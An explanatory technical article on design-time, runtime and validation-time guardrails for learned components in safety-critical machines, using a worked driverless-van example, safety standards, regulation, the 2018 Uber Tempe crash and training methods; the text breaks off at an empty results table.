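# Design-time, runtime and validation-time guardrails for AI components in safety-critical machines

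## Learned components, safety-critical machines and the three stages of guardrail

A safety-critical machine, such as a car, an airliner or a factory robot arm, is one whose failure can injure or kill someone. Until recently, engineers wrote every rule that such a machine followed. Many machines now also contain learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A typical example is the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Its developers collected many images, marked the people in them, and let an optimisation procedure adjust the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly agreed with the marks.

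Such networks make mistakes, so engineers add guardrails. A guardrail is any measure that prevents, detects or limits unsafe behaviour of a learned component. What a guardrail can achieve depends on where the learned component sits in the machine and how it fails.

The example here is an invented driverless delivery van with ordinary figures. It drives through a town at 15 m/s (54 km/h), brakes at 6 m/s², and needs 0.5 s after an obstacle comes into view for the brakes to take effect. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m in that time and another 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, so it needs 26.25 m to stop. If it first recognises a person 20 m ahead, it has 12.5 m left when braking begins, and it hits the person at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 12.5) ≈ 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h. Each further tenth of a second of delay adds 1.5 m to the stopping distance.

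### From the sensor to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the older way to build such a van, as a chain of separate modules that starts with the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains that a camera passes light through a lens and a colour filter onto a sensor chip, and a processor turns the result into an image. Lidar usually measures distance by timing laser pulses. Radar sends out millimetre radio waves and measures the range, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. The three complement one another. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, lidar captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras capture street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar provides velocity and a view through heavy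 rain, fog or dust.

The perception module turns these signals into a list of objects. Suppose one of them is a person 31 m ahead and 2 m to the right of the van's path, walking towards the path at 1.4 m/s. The prediction module extends that movement over the next few seconds and predicts that the person will reach the path after about 1.4 s. The planning module then computes a trajectory that stops the van in time, and the control module converts the trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

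Learned components are most common at the start of this chain. The typical vehicle architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight computer-vision components in perception alone. The modules that fuse their outputs and locate the vehicle may also be learned. Planning and control can be learned too, but conventional methods also exist for both. Perception has more need of learning because engineers can calculate braking from physics but have no equation for what a cyclist looks like.

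An end-to-end machine replaces the chain of modules with one learned policy that "directly translates sensor inputs into control commands" (*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, 2026). *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this change to a problem at the interfaces between modules. Developers may tune a perception module to a detection score that has little to do with good planning. For example, the score can count missing a pedestrian on the far pavement the same as missing one in the lane. End-to-end training avoids this by using errors in the final driving decision to correct every part of the network that contributed to them.

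In a modular van, engineers can compare the object list with the street and see whether the person is on it. A pure end-to-end network produces no such list, so they lose this way of looking inside the system. Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous vehicle research at the chip company NVIDIA, has said that systems developed this way "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers check each part and then reason from the parts to the whole.

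In practice the two designs have become more similar. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out, in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and does not dictate its architecture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such model, in which a fast network fuses the sensor data, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder turns both outputs into a trajectory. According to Waymo, the whole model is trained end to end but still outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so the system could be open to common-cause failure, where one flaw defeats both the model and its check. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the comparison. In Axios'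 *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai warned that even the best models hallucinate, at a time when competitors were pursuing single end-to-end systems.

### Data in place of a specification

Ordinary software starts from a written specification, such as "If the obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance, brake fully", which a programmer can implement and a tester can check. The National Academies observe that a learned component has a set of training examples instead, and that this set "will always be incomplete". A single colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels consists of about 6.2 million numbers, so a fleet can photograph only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

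Using a network on inputs between its training examples assumes smoothness, meaning that an input between two examples should produce an answer between their labels. This often holds, but Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the strong nonlinearity that makes these models so capable also allows a slight change in the input to change the output a great deal. A network can also agree with its examples for the wrong reason. The National Academies report a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. It satisfied the specification given by its training examples, but those examples did not show that bears also appear without snow.

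This disrupts the usual way of checking safety-critical work, which engineers draw as a V. Requirements run down the left arm, implementation sits at the bottom, and tests run up the right arm, each checking a requirement on the left. The safety researcher Philip Koopman describes the problem as "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". If the requirement is a dataset, there is no written statement to test against.

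Nolte and colleagues think that this puts too much of the blame on machine learning. A van in a town would meet situations that nobody listed in advance even if its software were written by hand. They want engineers to treat the risk from an open world and the risk from the model separately, because the remedies differ. Better analysis of the streets reduces the first, while the second requires examining the dataset and the network. The distinction is sound, but the two risks are hard to separate in practice for a learned component, since a gap in the developers' knowledge of the street usually leads to a gap in the training data.

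### Faults, insufficiencies and distribution shift

Suppose the van fails to brake for a child. There are three quite different ways in which this can happen.

Hardware may have broken. Possenti and colleagues list many such faults, including dead pixels in a camera and a lidar laser that loses power. Or someone may have made a mistake during development. For example, if the camera software stamps each image with the wrong time, the van places a running child where the child was 0.3 s ago. Such a development fault is present in every copy of the van from the first day.

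The remaining case is a functional insufficiency, a hazard that arises when nothing is broken but the function as built is not good enough for the situation. For example, the network does not recognise the child standing half hidden behind a parked car in low sun. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, with a perception module that misses an object on the road despite having no hardware or software fault. The cause can lie in the specification or in the performance. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates a specification cause with a motorway function that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out, and a performance cause with a front radar whose range is too short.

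The distinction matters because remedies for one kind of problem do not carry over to another. A second camera protects the van if the first fails, but it does little to protect the half-hidden child if both cameras feed the same network. The car industry therefore has separate standards for malfunctions and for insufficiencies. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this arrangement because keeping the two in step takes extra effort. The categories can also overlap: the National Academies count missing or misplaced labels in training images among the causes of poor perception, and these could equally well be classed as development faults or as insufficiencies.

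Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, reveals many functional insufficiencies. The National Academies name three causes. The training data may not cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), the stated road, weather and speed conditions for which the machine is intended. Some of the data may come from simulation, which never matches reality exactly. Rare cases may also become common, which is easy to overlook because training lowers the average error partly by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases.

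The third effect can be large, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the van's network misses 0.1% of adults and 2% of children. On a route where 1% of pedestrians are children, it misses 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12% of all pedestrians. Then a school opens and the share of children rises to 30%. The network now misses 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67% of all pedestrians, more than five times the earlier rate, although the van itself hasn't changed.

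### The three stages

Engineers can guard against such failures at three stages. A design-time guardrail is a limit built into the model's requirements, data, training or structure, or a property that engineers prove the trained model has. For the van, this might be a minimum number of examples of half-hidden children in the training set. A runtime guardrail is a mechanism that checks or overrides the model while the machine operates, such as a separate circuit that brakes when lidar detects something solid within the stopping distance. A validation-time guardrail is a test or statistical criterion that the finished machine must pass before release or after an update. The van's developers might simulate the parked-car scene several thousand times and refuse release if there are more than a set number of collisions.

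NVIDIA used this division in March 2025 when it launched Halos, a collection of chips, software, tools and inspection services for autonomous vehicles, though the measures themselves are older than the labels. Kani's *NVIDIA Launches NVIDIA Halos, a Full-Stack, Comprehensive Safety System for Autonomous Vehicles* lists "design-time, deployment-time and validation-time guardrails", where "deployment-time" means runtime. According to a product brief from NVIDIA (2025), software filters undesirable behaviour out of the data before training, and simulation fills gaps in the test data. In the vehicle, a conventional modular stack runs beside the end-to-end model, so that the vehicle either follows a validated plan from the model or switches to a fallback plan.

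In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) extended Halos to robots. The first user was Agility, which makes a humanoid warehouse robot. These descriptions come from a vendor writing about its own product. The accompanying figures (more than 18,000 engineering years, over 22,000 safety monitors, 330 research papers) measure effort, not rates of missed pedestrians or injuries. The operating system in the original Halos was certified to the strictest level of the car industry's standard for malfunctions. That certification is valuable, but an operating system can work perfectly while the model running on it fails to detect a child. At the robot launch, NVIDIA noted that some of the software was not yet available for safety applications. More recently, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* has sorted Halos by layers of hardware and software instead of by the three stages, but the three-stage division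 is still useful.

Validation comes before most operation, although NVIDIA lists it last. The van has to pass its tests before its first delivery, and validation is repeated with every update. The tests must therefore cover the runtime guardrails as well as the model, because the van goes into service with both.

### Is "guardrail" the right word?

John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York had objected to the word "guardrail" some months before Halos appeared. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announced their *AI Guardrails*, asked whether the concept is over-simplistic. A guardrail on a mountain road stands at a visible edge, but nobody can see where the safe region ends in a high-dimensional model. The van's camera image is a point in a space of 6.2 million dimensions, one for each number in the image. Somewhere in that space is a boundary between the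 images in which the network recognises the child and those in which it does not, but engineers cannot trace that boundary to place guardrails along it.

McDermid and colleagues turn instead to the hierarchy of controls, a ranking of protective measures that safety engineers have long used in workplaces. In its usual form it has five levels, and a designer should exhaust the upper ones before relying on those below:

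1. Elimination removes the hazard. The operator keeps the van out of the street where children play.
2. Substitution replaces the hazard with a smaller one. A van that drives at 10 m/s stops in 13.3 m, about half the original distance.
3. Engineering controls put a technical barrier between the hazard and people, such as an emergency brake that does not depend on the driving model.
4. Administrative controls are rules for people, for instance that depot staff clean the sensors before every trip.
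5. Personal protective equipment shields whoever is exposed. A warehouse worker near a robot can wear safety boots. A pedestrian in front of the van has nothing of the kind, so on public roads this level is nearly empty.

Most of what is called a guardrail belongs on the third level. The ranking is a reminder that a lower speed limit or a smaller ODD may protect the child better than a more sophisticated monitor.

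Engineering controls can sit outside the model or inside it, and the York group has an example of each. An aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift, when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. If a learned model flies the aircraft, a separate system can measure that angle and block any command that would exceed the limit. The designers of that system don't need to know how the model works. The other example is a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden jump in the dose can harm the patient, so the developers build the control into the model by training it to avoid such jumps. An outside limiter could also cap the jump, but the model would still recommend the wrong dose.

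The objection from York applies most strongly to inside controls, where the evidence that training has worked is statistical. It applies less to the stall limiter, because aerodynamics determines where the edge is and an instrument can measure the distance to it. The van's emergency brake, with its edge at 26.25 m, is comparable to the stall limiter if lidar measures the distance to the child directly. But if a learned network first has to decide whether there is an obstacle, the guardrail itself has the invisible boundary.

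## Deciding what the machine must never do

Engineers have to decide on a limit before a guardrail can enforce it. They do this through hazard analysis, which starts from the ways the machine could hurt people and ends with a list of requirements, each assigned to a part of the machine or to a guardrail.

### From hazards to requirements

The analysis starts from the van's functions rather than its parts. The engineers apply a fixed set of prompts to each function, such as "not at all", "too late" and "without reason". For the function "brake for a person in the path", the resulting behaviours are not braking, braking too late and braking hard on a clear road. The engineers then combine each behaviour with a situation, because hard braking harms nobody on an empty street but may kill a motorcyclist behind the van. They also list what could cause each behaviour when nothing in the van is broken,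 such as low sun or a parked car that half hides a child.

Next they rate each hazard on the three scales of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions: how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. The van meets pedestrians every day, a collision at 54 km/h can kill, and nobody on board can brake. Failing to brake therefore gets the highest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D. Braking without reason might get ASIL B, since the injuries are usually milder and most drivers behind the van can stop in time. A higher level means stricter rules for the development work that follows.

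Each serious hazard leads to a safety goal, which in this case is that the van must not seriously injure a pedestrian. No one can guarantee this for a machine that moves among people, so the engineers set a tolerable rate. For the van, it is 10⁻⁷ serious pedestrian collisions an hour, or one in ten million hours.

They also have to state the ODD in measurable terms, such as "no snow, and visibility above 100 m" rather than "good weather". The van's ODD might be mapped streets in one town, speeds up to 15 m/s, daylight, and dry or wet roads. It should also list who else uses those streets and where, including children between parked cars and people who cross the road away from a crossing. The runtime guardrails have to detect when the van has left its ODD.

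Aviation adds a second ODD for the learned component. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026), this narrower ODD captures the conditions under which the component must work as expected, and it guides the selection, collection and preparation of the training data. For the van's detector, it would give ranges for brightness and for the size of a person in the image, where the van's own ODD refers to daylight and streets.

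The engineers can derive numbers for the detector from the goal and the ODD. On a dry road the van needs 26.25 m to stop. If it can brake at only 4.5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 7.5 + 15² / (2 × 4.5) = 32.5 m. The engineers can either slow the van down in rain or require detection from, say, 35 m. Suppose they require detection from 35 m and the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,500 pixels. A child 1.1 m tall then appears 1.1 / 35 × 1,500 ≈ 47 pixels high, and a car that hides the lower half of the child leaves about 24. The requirement "do not hit children" therefore includes a requirement to detect people from about 24 pixels of visible height, and the training data must contain enough examples of this kind.

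Whatever risk remains needs a guardrail, and the engineers write down which one.

| Remaining risk | Guardrail | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain too few half-hidden children | A minimum number of such images | Design time |
| The detector misses a person anyway | A separate brake that reacts to lidar | Runtime |
| Snow begins during a delivery | A monitor for the ODD limits, and a stop at the roadside | Runtime |
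| An update makes the detector worse in low sun | A repeat of the low-sun tests before release | Validation time |

In practice, engineers go through these steps more than once. Excluding wet roads from the ODD, for example, removes the 35 m requirement but leaves the van in the depot whenever it rains.

### The van's failure budget

The target of 10⁻⁷ is at the lenient end of what developers discuss. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, put the death rate for human drivers at one per 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours of driving, depending on the region. They say that developers often ask for a rate about ten times lower, partly because the human figures include impaired drivers, but that the right target is open to debate.

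Suppose a pedestrian requires the van to brake once in 10 hours. The van may then fail in at most 10⁻⁷ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ of these encounters, or one in a million. A camera network alone is unlikely to be that reliable. If the learned detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, a second layer, such as the lidar brake, may miss at most 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000, of the cases that the detector missed.

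The last phrase is essential because the second figure is conditional. If each layer misses 1,000 people in a million encounters and the misses are independent, the two layers will share about one miss, and the van will meet its target. But if both often miss people in dark clothing in heavy rain, they might share 500. The second layer still misses only 1 in 1,000 of all pedestrians, so its test report looks the same. The collision rate is now 0.1 × 10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, 500 times the target. For a fleet of 1,000 vans that each drive 10 hours a day, that means one serious collision every two days instead of one in almost three years.

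Engineers therefore need to test the second layer on the detector's actual misses, but a single van produces only one miss in 10,000 hours of driving.

The budget is also rough. It counts every double miss as a serious collision, although some people will jump aside. It leaves no allowance for worn brakes or a badly planned trajectory, which also count towards the 10⁻⁷. An average can hide an unfair distribution of risk. Topan and colleagues cite Philip Koopman's example of a vehicle that is safer than human drivers overall, but whose accidents mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. The van could likewise meet its target while putting children at much greater risk than adults, so the engineers might set a separate limit for children.

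### Requirements that a test can settle

No test result could contradict a requirement such as "The van shall detect pedestrians reliably." A usable version specifies the event, the conditions and the tolerable rate. Topan and colleagues add that it must state how certain the developer has to be that the vehicle meets that rate. They offer four illustrative targets, the first three for cars that a driver still supervises and the last for driverless cars.

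| Requirement | Target |
|---|---|
| The emergency brake triggers in a standard consumer-test scenario in which a car turns across another's path | Pass every variation, with additional random changes |
| The car does not brake for nothing at high speed | 1 failure in 10,000 hours |
| The car avoids collisions that may cause serious injury when it crosses junctions without right of way | 1 conflict that people could not generally control in 20,000 hours |
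| The cameras make no obstacle errors that matter for a lane change | 1 failure in 10,000 hours |

The first target is the easiest to check, since it can be tested on a track in days. It is also the narrowest, because passing a scenario gives little evidence about scenarios that nobody wrote. Checking the others takes a great deal of driving. Topan and colleagues estimate that showing the 20,000-hour target with 95% confidence takes roughly 60,000 hours without an error.

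The camera target permits errors a thousand times more often than the van's budget permits serious collisions. The two figures are compatible because the van's detector also misses one person in 10,000 hours, and other layers have to provide the remaining factor of a thousand. It is harder to settle which obstacle errors "matter for a lane change". Until the developer defines this, two assessors could watch the same drive and count different numbers of failures.

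The target for unnecessary braking conflicts with all the others. A van that brakes at every shadow would never miss a child, but other drivers would keep hitting it from behind. An engineer who writes a requirement only for missed pedestrians risks causing these rear-end collisions, while one who worries only about false alarms risks the worse outcome of hitting a pedestrian, as Uber's test vehicle did in Tempe.

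### What the standards require

For ASIL D, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour, and it prescribes in detail how to develop and check software. It does not cover the case of the half-hidden child, whom the van can fail to detect even when nothing is broken.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies. Engineers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger these insufficiencies, reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither standard explains how to build a dataset. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for the data, training and evaluation of a vehicle's AI parts, and for the argument that those parts are safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement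 among countries than a full international standard.

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. The standard gives long lists of topics that the case must cover or give a reason for leaving out. It does not prescribe a development method or a failure rate. This approach suits new technology, but it makes the result depend on how well the assessor can spot a weak argument.

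A certificate for any of these standards needs careful reading. Topan and colleagues report that the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed NVIDIA's driverless system against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The assessment covered safety planning and testing strategy, which is useful to know, but it did not show how often the system fails to detect people.

Outside road vehicles, the general standard is IEC 61508, which defines safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a protective function that rarely has to act, SIL 3 means failing on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. That resembles the figure for the van's second layer, but it covers random hardware failures, not people a working sensor fails to detect. Using the SIL figure in the failure budget would therefore leave out those missed detections.

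IEC 61508 predates the present use of neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, fills some of the gap. It classifies AI by how much it influences a safety function and by whether existing safety methods can cover it fully, partly or not at all. Technical reports cannot contain binding requirements, but ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the same subject, can.

ISO 10218:2025, for industrial robots, is more concrete. One way to protect a worker near a robot arm is to keep a minimum distance. If the worker walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm needs 0.4 s to stop, the worker covers 0.64 m in that time. The engineer adds the arm's own movement and the sensor's error to this figure. A laser scanner with a known detection capability can enforce such a distance. If a learned camera system replaces the scanner, the engineer first has to establish how often it misses a worker,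 and needs the more general standards to do so.

Aviation is still developing its standard. In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also notes that written requirements may not fully describe a learned system. Its answer is learning assurance, in which developers provide evidence of how they selected and labelled the data, how they trained the model, and whether it generalises to new inputs. The second issue of EASA's concept paper sets out objectives for this, but EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment until August, adds reinforcement learning and aircraft functions that run with no human present.

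Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March, that the agency had yet to publish its responses, and that a second proposal would follow. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, lists the matching industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, as a draft due at the end of 2026, with an analysis of what is missing for reinforcement learning due in mid-2027. For now, an applicant with a learned component has to agree with EASA on much of the evidence case by case.

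### What the law requires

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries voted on two identical sets of rules because they belong to two different vehicle agreements. One set, UN Regulation No. 185, covers goods vehicles as well as cars, so it would apply to the van (GlobalAutoRegs summary, 2026).

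The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. United Nations (2026), the formal notice to those countries, is dated 30 July 2026 and gives them six months to do so.

Its approach is close to that of UL 4600. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the vote, explains that a manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft sets no single performance figure. The human-driver benchmark alone is therefore as hard to test as "detect pedestrians reliably". A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain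 how they determine and apply the benchmark, and does not presume that any one approach is better. The van's maker would have to defend the 10⁻⁷ figure rather than look it up. The EU's approval rule for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, also relies on the manufacturer's documentation, which must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

The EU's AI Act adds little directly for any of these machines. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the act relies on sector-specific laws to bring in its requirements for motor vehicles and civil aviation. The duties for AI safety components in other products start in August 2028.

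An amendment that took effect in July 2026 removed factory machines from the act's direct rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece, objects that the EU's Machinery Regulation has no equivalent duties on matters such as data governance, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. The regulation is due to replace an older directive in January 2027. As passed in 2023, it does require an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory, and the objection about data governance applies even if it does.

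### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

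The system could not properly deal with the woman, however, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was still more than 100 m away. The system then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her movement, so it treated her as either stationary or travelling along the neighbouring lane. It did not detect that she was fully in the car's path until 1.2 s before the impact.

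Uber could have foreseen such a crossing. The strip between the two carriageways had four signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing and a brick pattern that looked like a path. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But tests compare behaviour with requirements, so a system with no requirement to handle people in the middle of the road can pass every test derived from its specification.

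Besides the missing requirement, the system had a deliberate delay in emergency braking, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the system recognised an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If it could no longer avoid the collision after the delay, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

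The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of these restrictions. When the emergency began, the car was moving at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the pedestrian. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's software allowed, would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in just under 21 m. Both figures ignore the time brakes take to build up force, and Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could increase. At its limit of 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 s to reach the full 7 m/s², longer than the time left before impact. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have helped much less than removing the braking limits as well.

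The car already had another layer of protection, a Volvo emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that both systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its brake avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the true benefit may have been smaller. Even so, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

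That left the operator to deal with everything the system missed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But people who supervise a machine that usually works are known to become inattentive, and Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked how they behaved. In terms of the van's budget, Uber had assigned the whole conditional share to an operator without establishing how often that person would be watching the road.

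After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limit permits even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency brake switched on during automated driving and put a second operator back in the car.

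## Constraining the model through its data, training and structure

The van's engineers know from the hazard analysis that the model must detect people whose visible height is about 24 pixels or more. They cannot write this into the model as a rule, so they have to influence how it behaves indirectly. They can choose its training data, disturb its inputs during training, penalise unsafe behaviour, or build the network so that some outputs are impossible.

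### Choosing and cleaning the data

Rueß and Burton (2022) write in *Safe AI* that a network relies heavily on "complete" and "correct" data (their quotation marks). To judge completeness, engineers divide the ODD into conditions and count the examples of each combination. For the van, three kinds of daylight, two road surfaces, three degrees of concealment, four kinds of person, three distances and four positions on the street make 864 combinations. If the fleet has recorded 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, the average is 116 per combination. But most of the encounters will be with adults in plain view on the pavement, and there may be only two with half-hidden children in low sun. The engineers then have to search for more examples, stage the scene with dummies or simulate it.

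Developers should count encounters rather than images. A camera that takes ten images a second and watches one child for 20 s produces 200 images of the same child in the same coat. Near-copies also spoil the held-out test, which uses data kept out of training, if they appear in both the training and test data. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by never splitting one vehicle's recordings from one day between training and testing.

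The study, mostly by researchers at Waymo, also shows how much the choice of training data matters. They trained a model to imitate human drivers on 6.4 million ten-second recordings from San Francisco. In simulation, it hit something or left the road in 4.35% of all test scenes and 9.74% of the hardest 1%. They then trained the same kind of model on only 400,000 recordings, which another model had picked out as the most likely to lead to a collision or near miss. The failure rate fell to 3.64% over all scenes and 5.79% on the hardest. When they narrowed the selection to the 40,000 hardest recordings, the rates rose to 6.85% and 7.66%, probably because the model saw too little driving of any kind.

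The correctness of training data includes the behaviour of the people in the recordings. A model that imitates drivers who roll through stop signs will also roll through them, so developers remove such scenes, as NVIDIA does with its filters. But filters can also remove useful examples. If a driver brakes late and then steers safely around a child, removing the scene because of the late braking also removes a rare and valuable example of steering.

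Recordings in which a person took over from the driving model contain the same mixture. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), imitating the people who took over raised the success rate in difficult closed-loop scenarios from 70.87% to 75.30%, and a method designed for imperfect takeovers raised it to 81.60%. In one scene, the original model braked at no more than 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained model reached 3.8 m/s² and stopped in time. At the van's speed, braking at these rates would take 45 m and 30 m, so even the retrained model would brake too gently to stop for a child who appears 26 m ahead.

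Developers can also generate the dangerous scenes. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) searched for movements of other road users that would make a particular driving model crash. They paired each with a safe escape route and retrained the model on 50 such scenes. On NeuroNCAP, a simulated crash test, retraining cut the collision rate of the SparseDrive model from 28.0% to 12.2% and that of DiffusionDrive from 37.5% to 19.2%. But when they retrained DiffusionDrive on the scenes made for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points, instead of 18.3. A developer who changes the model may therefore have to generate the scenes again.

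*CriticalScenes* (2026) reports a similar reduction for SparseDrive on the same benchmark, from 52.7% to 28.2%. The starting rates differ so much between the studies that only the change within each one is informative. A third model, UniAD, barely improved in the simulated crash test (66.7% to 65.2%), although it became much better at predicting the routes in recordings. Developers who measure only route-prediction accuracy could easily believe they had made the model safer.

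Extra data also improves only the behaviour that is scored during training. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes how the model in openpilot, a driver-assistance system, was trained further in scenes reconstructed from real drives. The training corrected the car's sideways position but not its braking. The model followed its route better, but the number of scenes with an at-fault frontal collision stayed at 15.

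### Training against perturbed inputs

In adversarial training, developers search for tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, that make the network give the wrong answer, and then train the network on them. Written formally, they look for the network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no element of δ exceeds ε.

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f_θ(x + δ) the network's answer to the altered image, and L the size of the error. The inner step looks for the alteration δ that causes the largest error. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average of these errors over the training images. A common choice for ε is 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3%.

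RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks of this size. Its best-known test uses small images in ten classes. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best network in the current table, trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, gets 93.68% of the unaltered images and 73.71% of the attacked ones right. Its accuracy under attack is up from 44.04% for an early adversarially trained network from 2018. But the National Academies concluded from an earlier version of the ranking that researchers had not been able to get "much more than 70 percent", and this still holds. The newest entries date from 2024, so better networks may exist that nobody has submitted. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best listed accuracy under attack is about 42.7%.

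All these figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack can only lower them. One network in the ten-class table scored 75.28% under the standard attacks and 73.10% under a better one. A lower limit requires proof that no alteration within ε changes the answer. The only network listed as verifiably robust has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and classifies fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly.

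The 73.71% applies when each pixel is changed in the most damaging way, which rain would not do, so it doesn't predict how many pedestrians the van would recognise in the rain. An attacker would need access to the camera's data to make such changes. But many ordinary changes are much larger than 3%. If a child swaps a white coat for a black one, hundreds of pixels change by most of their range. Engineers therefore also train on images with artificial rain, blur, glare and dirt. This helps with similar disturbances, but it doesn't add any more children to the data.

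### Reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

*OPTED* (2026) describes another weakness of imitation, compounding errors. If the van drifts 20 cm from the route a human would take, it sees a slightly unfamiliar view, makes a slightly larger error, and soon reaches a position that appears in no recording. In reinforcement learning, the model instead drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for the result, so it also learns from its own mistakes.

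Lu and colleagues combined imitation learning with reinforcement learning. Their model imitated human drivers but also received a penalty when it came within 1 m of another vehicle or too near the edge of the road. At 0.4 m from a vehicle, the penalty was 0.6. They compared the model with two kinds of imitation learning and with reinforcement learning alone, all trained on the same 400,000 difficult recordings.

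| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
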